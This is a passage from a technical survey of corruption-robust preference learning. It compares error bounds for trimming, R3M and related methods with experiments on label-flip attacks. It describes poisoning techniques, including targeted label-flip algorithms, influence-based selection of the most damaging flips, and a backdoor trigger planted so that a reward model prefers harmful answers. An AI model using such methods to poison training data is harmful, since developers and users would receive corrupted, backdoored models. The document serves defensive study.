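The next table assumes 5% hostile annotators and enough votes to make chance negligible. Its second column lists every true margin that could have produced each observed share.

| A's share of the votes | Possible true margins | Error no method can avoid | Worst error of maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.0% | −0.11 to 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 69.5% | 0.75 to 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
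| 90.5% | 2.20 to 3.00 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 94.4% | 2.76 to 5.00 | 1.12 | 2.18 |
| 96.0% | 3.12 or more | unlimited | unlimited |

The maximum-likelihood fit always lies within the possible range, so its worst error is at most twice the unavoidable one. If the adversary instead chooses which votes to flip, a better method would barely reduce the error. With 5% of votes flipped and a true margin of 1, the unavoidable error is 0.23 and the maximum-likelihood error is 0.24.

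When votes are anonymous and arrive in random order, A's win count contains all the information they give about the margin. Maximum likelihood converts that count into a margin by a one-to-one formula, so it loses none of it, and any other estimator can only convert the same count differently. A developer who is sure that α is 5% could report the middle of the range of possible margins. For a win share of 94.4%, that is 3.88, compared with 2.82 from maximum likelihood. This halves the worst-case error, but it overstates the margin by more than 1 if the annotators were all honest.

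To do better, the developer needs information beyond the vote count, such as which votes came from the same person. The panels in Byzantine Spectral Ranking could use this information to filter out colluding voters, and models of individual annotator reliability rely on the same idea.

### Many features

With many features, the adversary can spread its flips across the data to hide the largest possible change in reward. Two rewards are indistinguishable if their choice probabilities differ by at most 2ε on average over the comparisons.

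For normally distributed features and margins near zero, this gives an unavoidable error of about 1.25ε/c in the data-weighted norm. The upper bound on maximum likelihood's deviation at 1% flips was 2.9ε/c, so no other method could improve on maximum likelihood by more than a factor of about 2.3.

Every estimator is more vulnerable in directions that few comparisons test. In the data set with 9,900 comparisons about helpfulness and 100 about caution, suppose the more cautious answer wins 50 of the 100. Annotators might favour caution by 1.10, and an adversary flipped 25 of their 75 votes for it, or they might dislike caution by 1.10, and the adversary flipped 25 votes the other way. Both cases produce the same votes, so corrupting 0.25% of the data is enough to prevent any estimator from determining the sign of the weight. The unavoidable error here is 0.11 in the data-weighted norm, a little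 over twice √ε. The general √ε/c bound on maximum likelihood therefore has the right dependence on ε for features like these, and a better estimator can improve only the constant.

The error is due to maximum likelihood when the corrupted votes contradict the rest of the data and the estimator averages them in anyway. Suppose the reward is a single feature multiplied by a weight whose true value is 1. In 900 comparisons the two responses differ by one unit of the feature, and the better one wins 658 times. In another 100 they differ by three units, and the better one wins 95 times. An adversary flips 75 of those 95 votes. Each flip pulls three times as hard on the weight as it would on a one-unit pair, and the maximum-likelihood estimate drops from 1.00 to 0.27.

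Yet the 900 untouched comparisons still fit a weight of 1 exactly. Any other weight would need more than 75 flips to explain the votes. A developer who chose the reward that requires the fewest flips would recover 1.00 without knowing ε.

This rule's error is at most twice the unavoidable one, at least when each kind of pair has enough votes for the shares to be known. If the true reward needs at most εn flips to explain the data, so does the chosen one, and their choice probabilities differ by at most 2ε on average. The adversary could therefore have made the two rewards indistinguishable, which gives the bound. In practice the rule has two serious problems. The number of flips is not a convex function of the weights, so finding the minimum can be very slow, and most pairs in reward-model data have only one vote.

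The choice of method can matter much more when the adversary also controls the measurements. For the mean of normal data, Chen, Gao and Ren compare two generalizations of the median. Once contamination dominates, taking the median of each coordinate separately gives a worst-case error of order ε√d, while Tukey's median, which takes every direction in the data into account, gives an error of order ε. With 10,000 observations in 100 dimensions, Tukey's median can tolerate on the order of 1,000 outliers before its error exceeds the rate for clean data, and the coordinate-wise median only about 100. Methods like Tukey's median are hard to compute in high dimensions.

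### Trimmed maximum likelihood

Mandal and colleagues use a method that a computer can run at larger sizes, the trimmed maximum likelihood described earlier. In their version, the alternation between choosing comparisons and refitting goes as follows:

1. Start with all weights at zero.
2. Under the current weights, compute the likelihood of each recorded choice, and keep the (1 − ε)N most likely.
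3. Refit the weights to those comparisons by maximum likelihood, with a cap on the length of the weight vector.
4. Return to step 2, and stop when the likelihood improves by less than ε².

When all weights are zero, every choice has likelihood one half, so the first selection is arbitrary. The procedure stops when small changes no longer help much, and the solution it has reached may not be the best overall.

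In the example with 75 flips, the first fit gives a weight of about 0.27. Under that fit, the 80 votes against the better response on three-unit pairs are the least likely in the data. Trimming 7.5% of the votes removes 75 of these 80. Refitting then raises the weight to 0.94, and the next round selects the same votes to trim.

The alternating steps are enough when only the labels are false. To handle rewritten features, Mandal and colleagues split the data into three parts. They use the first part to estimate, with a method that tolerates outliers, how widely honest feature differences spread in each direction. They rescale the second part so that every direction has the same spread, remove comparisons that lie too far from the others, and run trimmed maximum likelihood on the rest. They use the third part to train the policy, the rule the finished system follows to choose its responses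 or actions.

Trimming can't avoid the limit for a single pair, and it can do worse than maximum likelihood. With a true margin of 1 and 5% trimming, if 5% of annotators always vote for B, trimming returns exactly 1.00 and maximum likelihood returns 0.82. If they always vote for A, trimming returns 1.29 and maximum likelihood returns 1.07. If everyone is honest, trimming returns 1.21 and maximum likelihood returns 1.00.

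### Which rates concern the reward

Mandal and colleagues prove guarantees with three different powers of ε, and only one of them is a rate for the reward weights. It requires uniform coverage, meaning that the honest feature differences have a mean square of at least ξL in every direction, where L limits the length of the features. The near-linear bound mentioned earlier, on the distance between the fitted and true weights, is in full of order

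(ε/ξ) · e^(2L + √log(1/ε)),

which they write as ε^(1−o(1)) because the extra factor grows more slowly than any power of 1/ε.

At realistic values of ε, this near-linear rate has little or no advantage over √ε. At 1% corruption, ε·e^√log(1/ε) is 0.086 and √ε is 0.100. Above 1.8%, the near-linear rate is the larger of the two, though it is much smaller when corruption is low (0.014 against 0.032 at 0.1%). The factor e^(2L) is also large. The proof uses L to bound the margins too, and at L = 3 the factor is 403, while 1/c at a margin of 3 is only 22.

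The guarantee also requires ξ to be at least 5ε. In the data on helpfulness and caution, with L = 1, ξ is 0.01, so the theorem applies only if the adversary controls at most 20 of the 10,000 comparisons. This limit is low, but just 25 flips were enough to prevent any method from determining the sign of a weight of 1.10.

The other results concern the policy. They limit how much true reward the trained policy loses compared with a target policy, and a policy can be good even when the reward is wrong about things that never come up. Under uniform coverage the policy's loss has the same ε^(1−o(1)) rate as the reward. The two weaker assumptions ask only that the data cover what the target policy does:

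- If the data cover every direction in which the target policy's behaviour differs from a comparison policy's, the loss is of order ε^(1/4) for small ε. This assumption limits the "relative condition number".
- If the target policy's average features lie in well-covered directions, which a "generalized coverage ratio" measures, the loss is of order √ε.

The slower ε^(1/4) rate comes from how Mandal and colleagues search for a policy, not from how well the reward can be estimated from the votes. They look for a policy that does well even under the worst reward compatible with the data, and they treat two cases whose assumptions don't imply each other. In the first, their reinforcement-learning routine returns only how good a policy is, so they must estimate slopes by trying nearby rewards, which magnifies the routine's errors. For the second, they build a routine that returns the slopes directly.

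Under partial coverage, their result for the reward is the limit on log-likelihood loss described earlier, not a bound on the distance between the weights. Converting the limit's ε term into error in the predicted margins gives √ε, the same exponent that ordinary maximum likelihood had under label flips. Trimming adds protection against an adversary who also rewrites the features.

These guarantees require a great deal of data. With 100 features and 1% corruption, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the guarantee for the weights requires a million comparisons. The √ε guarantee for the policy requires d⁴/ε², or 10¹², and the ε^(1/4) guarantee requires d⁵/ε³, or 10¹⁶. Even with that much data, the √ε guarantee's bound on the policy's loss, d^(3/2)√ε, is 100. Mandal and colleagues' assumptions keep every reward in a one-step problem between −10 and 10, so no policy could lose more than 20.

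### Sparse outliers

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduces R3M, which gives every comparison its own correction δ instead of deleting suspicious comparisons. The method adds δ to the margin in favour of the recorded winner. It fits the corrections and the reward together, with a penalty of λ|δ| that keeps most corrections at zero. A large δ marks a vote that strongly conflicts with the fitted reward.

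If m is the fitted margin of the recorded winner, the best correction is

δ = max( log(1/λ − 1) − m, 0 ).

A vote normally influences the fit with strength 1 − σ(m). R3M's correction keeps every vote in the data but caps this strength at λ.

A low cap also weakens honest minority votes. On a single pair with a true margin of 1 and no adversary, λ = 0.7 gives a fitted margin of 1.06, but λ = 0.1 gives 3.27.

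Bukharin and colleagues prove that R3M's squared data-weighted error is of order (s + d)/n, where s is the number of corrupted comparisons, d is the number of prompt-response combinations, each with its own score, and n is the total number of comparisons. If s is no larger than d, the error shrinks as fast as it would on clean data. With 100 scores, that allows about 100 corrupted comparisons, whether the data set has 10,000 comparisons or a million. If a fixed share ε of the comparisons is corrupted, the error levels off at order √ε, and R3M no longer recovers the true reward as data accumulate.

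The theorem doesn't show that the corrections help, though, because its penalty corresponds to λ = 1 in the formula above. No vote's pull can exceed 1, so every correction is zero and the estimator is ordinary maximum likelihood with a cap on the rewards. The theorem's √ε bound is the familiar one for maximum likelihood, with a larger constant.

The theorem also assumes that corruption shifts each margin by at most a fixed amount. On a pair with a true margin of 3, an annotator who votes for the worse response 95% of the time shifts the margin by 6. The bound divides by the curvature at 9, the sum of the true margin and the shift, which multiplies the bound by about 8,100. An annotator who always votes for the worse response shifts the margin by an infinite amount, so the theorem does not cover that case.

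The evidence for the corrections comes from experiments that used smaller values of λ. Bukharin and colleagues trained simulated robots on artificial preferences with three kinds of error. The kind closest to a deliberate attack flips the labels of the pairs with the widest true margins. For one robot, HalfCheetah, flipping 6.25% of labels this way left R3M with 90% of the return that the true reward would have produced, slightly below the 94% of ordinary fitting. At 25% flips, both methods failed, with R3M keeping 21% and ordinary fitting 9%. R3M did better in nearly all the other tests, though the two methods' results often overlapped across the ten runs.

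They also applied the corrections to DPO on two public sets of human preferences, without adding any errors. Claude 3 Sonnet compared the trained models' outputs with those of the model before preference training. The corrections raised the win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% on dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summarization. Deleting suspicious pairs and retraining gave a slightly higher win rate on summarization, 62.6%. None of these experiments included an adversary who knew about the defence.

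### The guarantees of 2025 and 2026

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to the policy in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*. Their method, DPO-COV, combines R3M's corrections with a penalty on long answers and a term that discourages responses the data barely cover. They also fix an error in the earlier likelihood, which gave the two possible votes probabilities that didn't add up to 1. The fix doesn't change the size of the fitted corrections.

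Their bound on the policy's loss grows with √(C/n), where C is the total corruption, the sum of all the shifts in margin. For a fixed share ε of corrupted votes, the bound again grows as √ε. The theorem requires λ to be at least σ(R), where R is the range of possible rewards. No fitted margin can be below −R, so all the corrections are zero in this theorem too. The best value of λ in their experiments was 0.7, which the theorem covers only if R is below 0.85.

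Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, consider several agents, each with its own reward. They run trimmed maximum likelihood once per agent and then search for an equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone. The error is the sum of what each agent could still gain by such a change. It is of order ε^(1−o(1)) when the data cover every direction, and √ε when they cover only an equilibrium and each agent's deviations from it. Both searches are too slow to run at scale, but Nika and colleagues find a faster algorithm with the same √ε rate for a looser kind of equilibrium.

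An online learner has an advantage because it chooses what to compare next. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) lets an adversary flip at most C labels over K episodes, with one comparison per episode. The algorithm gives less weight to comparisons in directions it has seldom explored, where a false label would do the most harm. It fixes each weight before the label arrives, so the adversary can't influence the weight. The average loss per episode is of order (d/c)(1/√K + C/K). The corruption term is linear in the corrupted share ε = C/K, but it carries a factor of d that the bound for normal features did not have.

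With 10,000 episodes, the corruption term exceeds the sampling term when there are more than 100 flips. Ni and Lai mainly study developers who care about the worst outcomes. If the goal is to maximize the average reward in the worst 5% of cases, the corruption term becomes 20 times larger and the sampling term only about 4.5 times larger, so the threshold falls to about 22 flips.

The next table collects the guarantees for one-step problems. It leaves out constants, logarithms, and the factors for curvature and coverage.

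| Guarantee | Error it limits | Corruption | Sampling | Required input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues, uniform coverage | reward weights | ε^(1−o(1)) | smaller once n > d/ε² | ε |
| The same | policy | √d · ε^(1−o(1)) | smaller once n > poly(d)/ε² | ε |
| The same, coverage ratio | policy | d^(3/2) · √ε | smaller once n > d⁴/ε² | ε |
| The same, condition number | policy | d^(3/4) · ε^(1/4) | smaller once n > d⁵/ε³ | ε |
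| Bukharin and colleagues | predicted margins | √ε | √(d/n) | cap on rewards |
| Chen and colleagues | policy | √(average shift in margin) | √(d/n) | total shift, reward range |
| Nika and colleagues, uniform coverage | equilibrium | ε^(1−o(1)) | poly(d)/√n | ε |
| The same, equilibrium covered | equilibrium | d^(3/4) · √ε | poly(d)/√n | ε |
| Ni and Lai | average loss per episode | d · ε | d/√n | largest number of flips |

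### Setting the limit on corruption

Most of these methods need an upper limit on the corruption in advance. Trimming takes ε directly, Ni and Lai's algorithm takes C, and DPO-COV needs the total corruption to set how cautiously it treats unfamiliar responses. The guarantee doesn't apply if the actual corruption exceeds the limit. Setting the limit too high keeps the guarantee valid but weakens it, and can distort the fit.

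The single-weight example shows both effects. The true weight is 1, and the attack flips 7.5% of the labels.

| Share trimmed | Fitted weight, attacked data | Fitted weight, honest data |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| 2% | 0.39 | 1.12 |
| 7.5% | 0.94 | 1.38 |
| 15% | 1.35 | 1.93 |

Trimming 2% barely helps, because 55 of the flipped votes must remain in the data. Trimming 15% removes all the surprising votes on three-unit pairs and then starts removing honest votes for the worse response. On honest data, every level of trimming inflates the weight, as deleting surprising votes did for a single pair.

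The developer can't determine the right limit from the votes alone. The smallest number of flips that would make the data fit some reward is a lower limit on the corruption, if there are enough votes to rule out chance. In this example, it gives the correct 7.5%. But if an adversary imitates a different reward, the votes fit that reward without any flips, so an upper limit has to come from what the developer knows about the annotators and their accounts.

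## Linear-model experiments set against the bounds

A correct bound can be too loose to help a developer. For a single pair of responses, we can compare a bound with the exact answer. If an adversary flips a fraction ε = 5% of the votes to the worse response, the fitted margin falls by 0.77 when the true margin is 3 and by 2.19 when it is 5. Dividing ε by the curvature at the true margin gives bounds of 1.11 and 7.5, which are 1.4 and 3.4 times the actual falls. This ratio grows with the margin. The bounds cover only flips that shrink the margin, because flipping 5% the other way makes both fitted margins infinite.

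With many features there is no exact formula to compare against, so a developer needs other ways to judge a bound.

### Two tests for a bound

If margins are capped at B, a bound on predicted margins is vacuous when it exceeds 2B. The table compares the general bound, √ε/c, with this threshold when 5% of labels are flipped.

| Cap B | Bound at 5% flips | Greatest possible deviation | Bound can't rule out erasing the reward above |
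|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 2 | 3.9% flips |
| 3 | 4.9 | 6 | 1.8% flips |
| 5 | 34 | 10 | 0.11% flips |

The bound is vacuous at a cap of 5 but passes at caps of 1 and 3. Passing is a low standard, because a bound can pass and still exceed B. Setting every weight to zero changes the predicted margins by at most B, since no clean margin is larger. A bound above B therefore allows for an attack that erases everything the model has learned. At 5% flips, the general bound exceeds B at all three caps. The last column shows the share of flips at which it first does so. That share is generous to the bound, because most clean margins are well below the cap.

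### Flipping 48,000 labels

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026), Yang and colleagues prove a bound for linear models and also measure the effects of attacks, which can be compared with the bound. They trained on 160,000 Reddit comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences data and flipped 30% of the labels. They call this a severe stress test and don't claim that real attacks are this large.

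A small pre-trained text encoder turned each prompt and response into a vector of 384 numbers, rescaled to length 1. The difference between the two vectors in a pair therefore has length at most 2. This difference is zero for 35,256 of the training pairs, probably because a long prompt used up the 256 tokens that the encoder reads. Flipping the label on one of these pairs has no effect.

The experiments used DPO with a log-linear policy, which gives each response a probability proportional to e^(θ·φ). The DPO loss is then exactly the Bradley-Terry loss for a linear reward with weights θ − θ_ref, where θ_ref is the reference policy's parameter vector, so the results also apply to linear reward models. The clean reward weight vector has a norm of about 20.

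The experiment uses three attacks. One flips random labels as a control, and another flips the labels of the pairs with the longest feature differences. The targeted attack, BMP-A, comes from Yang and colleagues' earlier work and aims to reverse the whole reward by changing the sign of every clean weight. It computes the total push the flips must supply, picks the pair whose feature difference best matches that push, and subtracts that difference from the total. It then repeats the process with what remains until it has made all 48,000 flips.

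Yang and colleagues propose two defences that rank pairs by the length of their feature difference. An attack does not change this ranking, because flipping a label reverses the difference without changing its length. Trim-K deletes the K longest pairs. Soft-Trim-K keeps them but reduces their weight, which in this experiment ranges from 0.09 for the longest pair to almost 1 for the shortest of the K. Neither defence involves identifying the false labels. Yang and colleagues also test each one with a quadratic penalty that pulls the model's weights towards the reference.

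They measure damage on 5,000 held-out prompts, each with 100 candidate responses, 98 of them drawn at random from the training data. For each prompt, they compute the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the clean and attacked policies. This is the log ratio of the two policies' probabilities, averaged under the clean policy, and it is zero when the policies are identical.

| Training method | Random flips | Longest pairs flipped | Targeted flips |
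|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| DPO corrected for random flips | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Without a defence, targeted flips do seven times as much damage as random ones by this measure. That fits the calculation for a single pair, in which random flips at this rate shrink small margins by about 60% but can't reverse them.

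The last row shows how badly a correction for careless labelling can fail against an adversary. Chowdhury and colleagues designed it in 2024 for labels that flip independently at a known rate. At a rate of 30%, it undoes the shrinkage from random flips by making every recorded label, including the adversary's, count 2.5 times as much in the fit.

Trim-K does best when the adversary flips the longest pairs, but that test is nearly circular. The attack and the defence use the same ranking, so the defence deletes every false label. Against the targeted attack, Trim-K does slightly worse than no defence. It deletes only 42% of the false labels. The remaining 27,768 make up a quarter of the smaller data set, and Trim-K also deletes an equal number of correct labels on long pairs.

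The penalty accounts for most of the protection against targeted flips. By itself it cuts the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130, and adding Trim-K lowers the divergence to 0.118. To check that this further reduction comes from the ranking, Yang and colleagues deleted the same number of pairs at random, which gave a divergence 0.009 higher. Without an attack, the penalty still produces a divergence of 0.069. Deleting 30% of clean data with Trim-K produces a divergence of 0.018, and Soft-Trim-K produces 0.007.

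In another experiment, the true attack share was 20% and the defender's assumed share ranged from 0% to 32%. On the Stanford data, trimming more pairs made Trim-K steadily worse without the penalty and slightly better with it. Yang and colleagues also chose the assumed share by comparing each result with the clean policy, which a real developer wouldn't have. Even then, only 15 of the 36 chosen shares were at least as large as the true one.

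### What the theorem guarantees

For Trim-K, Yang and colleagues prove that at every stage of training the attacked weights lie within

[ (Kδ + S)/n + Kδ/(n − K) ] / (c · λmin)

of the clean ones. Here S is the total length of the K deleted feature differences, and δ is the length of the longest one left. λmin is the smallest eigenvalue of M for the remaining pairs, and c is the smallest curvature that any remaining pair could have while the weights stay within a distance R of the reference. The KL divergence is then at most half the square of this distance. They state that result with the two policies in the opposite order from the measurements, but their proof covers both. Soft-Trim-K has a theorem of the same form, with weighted averages.

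The first term in the bracket covers the harm from deleting clean data, and the second covers the flips that trimming misses. Without any defence, the same argument gives a bracket of S/n. Since the bracket for Trim-K is always larger than S/n, this form of the guarantee can be tighter than the one for ordinary DPO only if its denominator is larger. A sharper form replaces the first term with the actual bias that trimming introduces, which may be much smaller.

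Yang and colleagues don't report λmin, c or R for their data, but the number of features is enough to show that the guarantee is vacuous:

- Every deleted difference is at least δ long, so at 30% flips the bracket is at least 1.03δ.
- The 384 eigenvalues add up to the mean squared length of the remaining differences, which is at most δ². The smallest eigenvalue is therefore at most δ²/384, provided the differences span all 384 dimensions.
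- Within a distance R of the reference, the longest remaining pair can reach a margin of Rδ, so c is at most the curvature at that margin.

A margin multiplied by its own curvature never exceeds 0.224, so the guaranteed distance is at least 1.03 × 384 × R / 0.224, or about 1,760R. But two sets of weights both within R of the reference can't be more than 2R apart, so the guarantee is at least 880 times too large to be informative, whatever the features look like. It would still be about 370 times too large if trimming introduced no bias.

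R must be at least 20, because the clean weights lie that far from the reference, so the upper bound on the distance is at least 35,000. Yang and colleagues measured distances for Trim-K of 8 when the adversary flipped the longest pairs and 32 under targeted flips. Squaring and halving 35,000 gives an upper bound of more than 600 million on the KL divergence, compared with measured values of 0.018 and 0.335.

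For a smaller share of flips, the same reasoning shows that the Trim-K guarantee with 384 features is vacuous unless K is below about 0.04% of the data, or 62 of 160,000 labels.

The penalty's strength of 0.001 replaces a curvature term that can be at most 0.000003 here, which lowers the limit on the distance to about 1,030δ + R. This limit is still vacuous unless every remaining feature difference is shorter than about R/1,030. With R = 20, that is about 0.02, while feature differences can be as long as 2.

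### Smaller attacks and the bound on predicted margins

The bound on predicted margins fits the experiments much better. Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on 6,000 comparisons at several sizes, this time measuring the KL divergence over only two candidates, the preferred and rejected responses in each held-out pair. These divergences are not comparable with the earlier ones, but they convert easily into margin changes. If an attack moves a margin by h, the two-candidate divergence is at most h²/8, so the root-mean-square change in margin is at least √(8 × KL).

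The next table applies that conversion to the Stanford data without any defence. Its last two columns give the bounds on D for normal features and for any features, using the highest possible curvature, 0.25. Wider margins would raise both the bounds and the estimate of the actual change.

| Share flipped | KL divergence | Change in margins, at least | Bound, normal features | Bound, any features |
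|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.015 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.035 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 1.26 |
| 20% | 0.076 | 0.78 | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| 30% | 0.110 | 0.94 | 1.87 | 2.19 |

The general bound is within a factor of three of the measured change at every size, and the bound for normal features is within a factor of two. The comparison is inexact because the bounds apply to training pairs and the measurements to held-out ones. The features also aren't normal, because many differences are zero. Even so, √ε/c would have predicted the right order of magnitude for the damage. The other two data sets give similar changes in margin, between 0.28 and 0.35 at 5% flips and between 0.75 and 0.98 at 30%.

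Whether these bounds also pass the stricter test depends on the size of the clean margins. The 30% attack is designed to reverse every margin and comes fairly close, so the typical clean margin is probably around 0.5 or 0.6. At 5% flips, the normal-features bound of 0.47 just about rules out an attack that erases the reward, but at 10% the bound is too loose to do so.

Small attacks also change which defence is best. At 5% flips, the penalty did more harm than the attack, and every method that used it had a higher divergence than ordinary DPO on all three data sets. On the Stanford data, the divergence was 0.030 with the penalty and 0.015 with ordinary DPO.

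Yang and colleagues' theorem covers only linear scores, but they found the same ordering with a very small neural network on fixed features. At 30% flips, the 100-candidate divergence was 0.213 without a defence, 0.297 with Trim-K, 0.141 with the penalty, and 0.115 with both.

### Where the slack comes from

The two bounds start from the same equation for the deviation, so the difference between them shows which steps lose the most.

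The bound is loose partly because the theorem uses the lowest curvature that any remaining pair could have anywhere within R of the reference. The margins in this data are mostly small, so their curvature is close to 0.25. Substituting 0.25 for c in the theorem reduces the smallest bound it can guarantee from 35,000 to 790. This substitution would not be justified for data with wide margins, where the typical curvature is low.

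The theorem also overstates the adversary's push because it adds up the lengths of the flipped feature differences as though they all pointed the same way. If the differences had equal length and pointed in random directions in 384 dimensions, an adversary who flipped the 30% of labels that best serve one chosen direction would get a combined push equal to only 6% of the flipped differences' total length, so the theorem would overstate the push 17-fold. Real differences cluster in some directions, so the actual overstatement is probably smaller.

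The largest source of slack in the bound is its treatment of the direction in which the comparisons vary least. Dividing by λmin assumes that the whole push goes in that direction, and converting the distance into a KL divergence assumes that the candidate responses vary as much as possible along it. In practice the responses hardly vary there, for the same reason that the comparisons don't.

Yang and colleagues report distances as well as divergences, so we can check this conversion separately. The targeted attack moved the weights of the undefended model by 30.7, and half the square of that is 471. The measured divergence was 0.289, about 1,600 times smaller. For small changes, the divergence is about half the variance of the change in score among the candidates, so a divergence of 0.289 means that scores moved by about 0.76 relative to one another, while the weights moved by 30.7. The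 bound on predicted margins avoids this loss because it does not convert to a distance between weights.

The bound may be tighter than the remaining difference suggests. The theorem covers an adversary who knows everything and finds the worst possible set of flips, while the experiments test particular attacks. BMP-A knows the clean data but chooses pairs one at a time. As written, it also ranks them by the absolute size of the match, so it can select a flip that pushes the wrong way. With 5% of the Stanford data flipped, it left 67% of the required push unmatched. A better attack might do more damage, so the measured values are lower limits on the worst case.

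### Adding up the influence of individual labels

A developer who has the data can replace these general constants with a calculation for the particular reward difference that matters. Suppose the concern is one pair of responses, such as a safe answer and a dangerous one, with feature difference z. The curvature matrix H at the fitted weights gives an estimate of how far each flip would move the margin between them:

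influence of flipping comparison i = s · zᵀH⁻¹x / n,

where s is +1 or −1 depending on which way the label flips, as before. The developer solves one system of linear equations to get H⁻¹z, and then needs only one multiplication of vectors per comparison. Adding up the K most harmful influences estimates the worst that K flips could do to that pair.

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) applies a similar first-order approximation to votes that are removed instead of flipped. It estimates the Maximum Influence Perturbation, the largest change in a chosen quantity that removing a given share of the data can cause. Flipping a vote has a larger effect than removing it. If the model gave the recorded outcome probability p, removing the vote takes away a push of (1 − p)x, whereas flipping it changes the push by x. A flip is therefore nearly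 four times as strong at p = 0.73 and 20 times as strong at p = 0.95.

In the helpfulness and caution example, the Euclidean bound was 1.27 for 25 flips in either direction. The sum of influences is also 1.27 for caution, where the actual shift is 1.07, but it is much tighter for helpfulness, where both the sum and the actual shift are 0.013.

For 10,000 comparisons with 100 normally distributed features, the general bound guaranteed that reversing a typical pair with a margin of 1 takes at least 4 flips, and the bound for normal features raised this to 65. Adding up the largest influences, with c = 0.197 throughout, predicts that about 71 flips are enough. The guarantee for normal features is therefore nearly as high as it could be, while the general one is far too low for such data. Reversing a margin of 1 takes 23% of the votes when they all concern the same pair, but the prediction is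 only 0.7% when the adversary can pick the most useful comparisons from a large data set with many features.

The estimate treats H as constant, so it fails when the attack changes the curvature a lot. As with a single pair, it is too low for flips that widen margins and too high for flips that narrow wide margins. In the single-weight example with 75 flips on three-unit pairs, it predicts a fall of 1.03, but refitting gives 0.73.

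The method also fails when there are fewer comparisons than features, since H then has no inverse. It is unreliable for any comparison that supplies most of the evidence about some direction, because flipping that label can completely change the curvature in that direction.

There is a limit on the error. If the attack moves no margin in the data by more than τ, the estimate is wrong by at most

(e^τ − 1) · √(zᵀH⁻¹z) · √(gᵀH⁻¹g),

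where g is now the sum of the flipped vectors divided by n. For τ = 0.1 the first factor is about 0.11. For larger attacks, the developer can flip the labels with the largest influences and refit the model. The refit shows what that attack really does. It can't rule out a worse one, so the developer still needs an upper bound as well.

### Certificates for online poisoning

These calculations all assume that the adversary acts once, on a finished data set. Some developers keep updating a reward model as new feedback arrives, which lets the adversary watch the model and adjust. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) computes upper limits on the damage in that setting. At each step the learner receives one data point. With probability ε, that point comes from an adversary who knows the current weights and may send anything within a fixed range.

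Their method uses a function λ that assigns a number to every possible set of weights. Over a long run the ups and downs of λ cancel out, so the average loss equals the average of the loss plus the expected change in λ at the next step. That average can't exceed the largest value that

loss now + expected change in λ

takes over all weights and all choices by the adversary. Any λ gives a valid limit, and some give much lower limits than others. Bose and colleagues restrict λ to quadratic functions, relax the parts of the problem that are hard to solve exactly, and let a convex optimization program look for the lowest limit. The limit holds for every strategy, including ones that nobody has thought of.

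They apply this to HelpSteer, a public data set in which people rate responses for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. They reduce a language model's output to 30 features and fit a linear reward with the hinge loss, which is zero once a prediction is right by a margin of 1. This isn't a Bradley-Terry model, since the data are ratings and the loss is not logistic. But the method only needs each data point to be a vector whose dot product with the weights should be positive. The winner's features minus the loser's form such a vector, so the method could also certify a hinge-loss reward model fitted to pairwise choices. A certificate for the logistic loss would need a new relaxation.

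The strength of the penalty on the weights, which Bose and colleagues call σ, matters here as it did for label flips. At each step, the penalty shrinks the weights by a fraction proportional to σ, and a data point adds a vector no longer than the learning rate. In the long run, the adversary's points can therefore contribute at most ε/σ to the average weights. At ε = 5%, this limit is 17 for the weakest penalty they tried (σ = 0.003) and 0.83 for the strongest (σ = 0.06).

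In the HelpSteer experiments, badly chosen penalties and learning rates produced both high certificates and high losses under actual attacks, so the certificates were useful for choosing between settings. But a model with all its weights at zero has a hinge loss of 1, so a certificate above 1 can't rule out an adversary who prevents the model from learning anything.

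## Poisoning experiments on neural reward models

Developers often fit a reward model by training the whole language model, not just a new last layer. The effect of a flipped label on the weights then changes during training, and the loss can have many minima, so the exact equation behind the linear bounds fails. Most of what we know about attacks on neural reward models comes from training one on poisoned data and measuring the result.

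### The first attacks

Three early studies fine-tuned versions of Meta's LLaMA language model as reward models, but the attacker had a different goal in each. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) planted a backdoor, which makes the model prefer harmful answers only when a secret trigger appears in the prompt. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a chatbot's answers longer, which costs users more if they pay by length. The third study, by Wu and colleagues, tried to raise or lower the score of one chosen response.

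| Study | Reward model and data | What the adversary changed | Share | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | LLaMA-2 7B, about 42,500 harmlessness comparisons from Anthropic | labels, and prompts (to add the trigger) | 0.5% | accuracy on prompts with the trigger is 43% | 73% without poisoning |
| Wang and colleagues | LLaMA-7B, harmlessness labels from PKU-SafeRLHF (330,000 comparisons) | labels | 5% | the trained chatbot's answers are longer than a clean chatbot's 73% of the time | 57% with randomly chosen flips |
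| Wu and colleagues | LLaMA-7B, harmlessness labels from a 30,000-comparison version | labels | 0.3% | 100% success in promoting or demoting the target | other attacks |

None of the comparisons in the last column uses undirected random flips. Wang and colleagues come closest, but they drew their random flips only from pairs where annotators had preferred the shorter answer, so every flip already favoured length. The gap between 57% and 73% is therefore the gain from choosing flips carefully rather than at random when both attacks favour length. At 1% flips, careful choice added no clear advantage.

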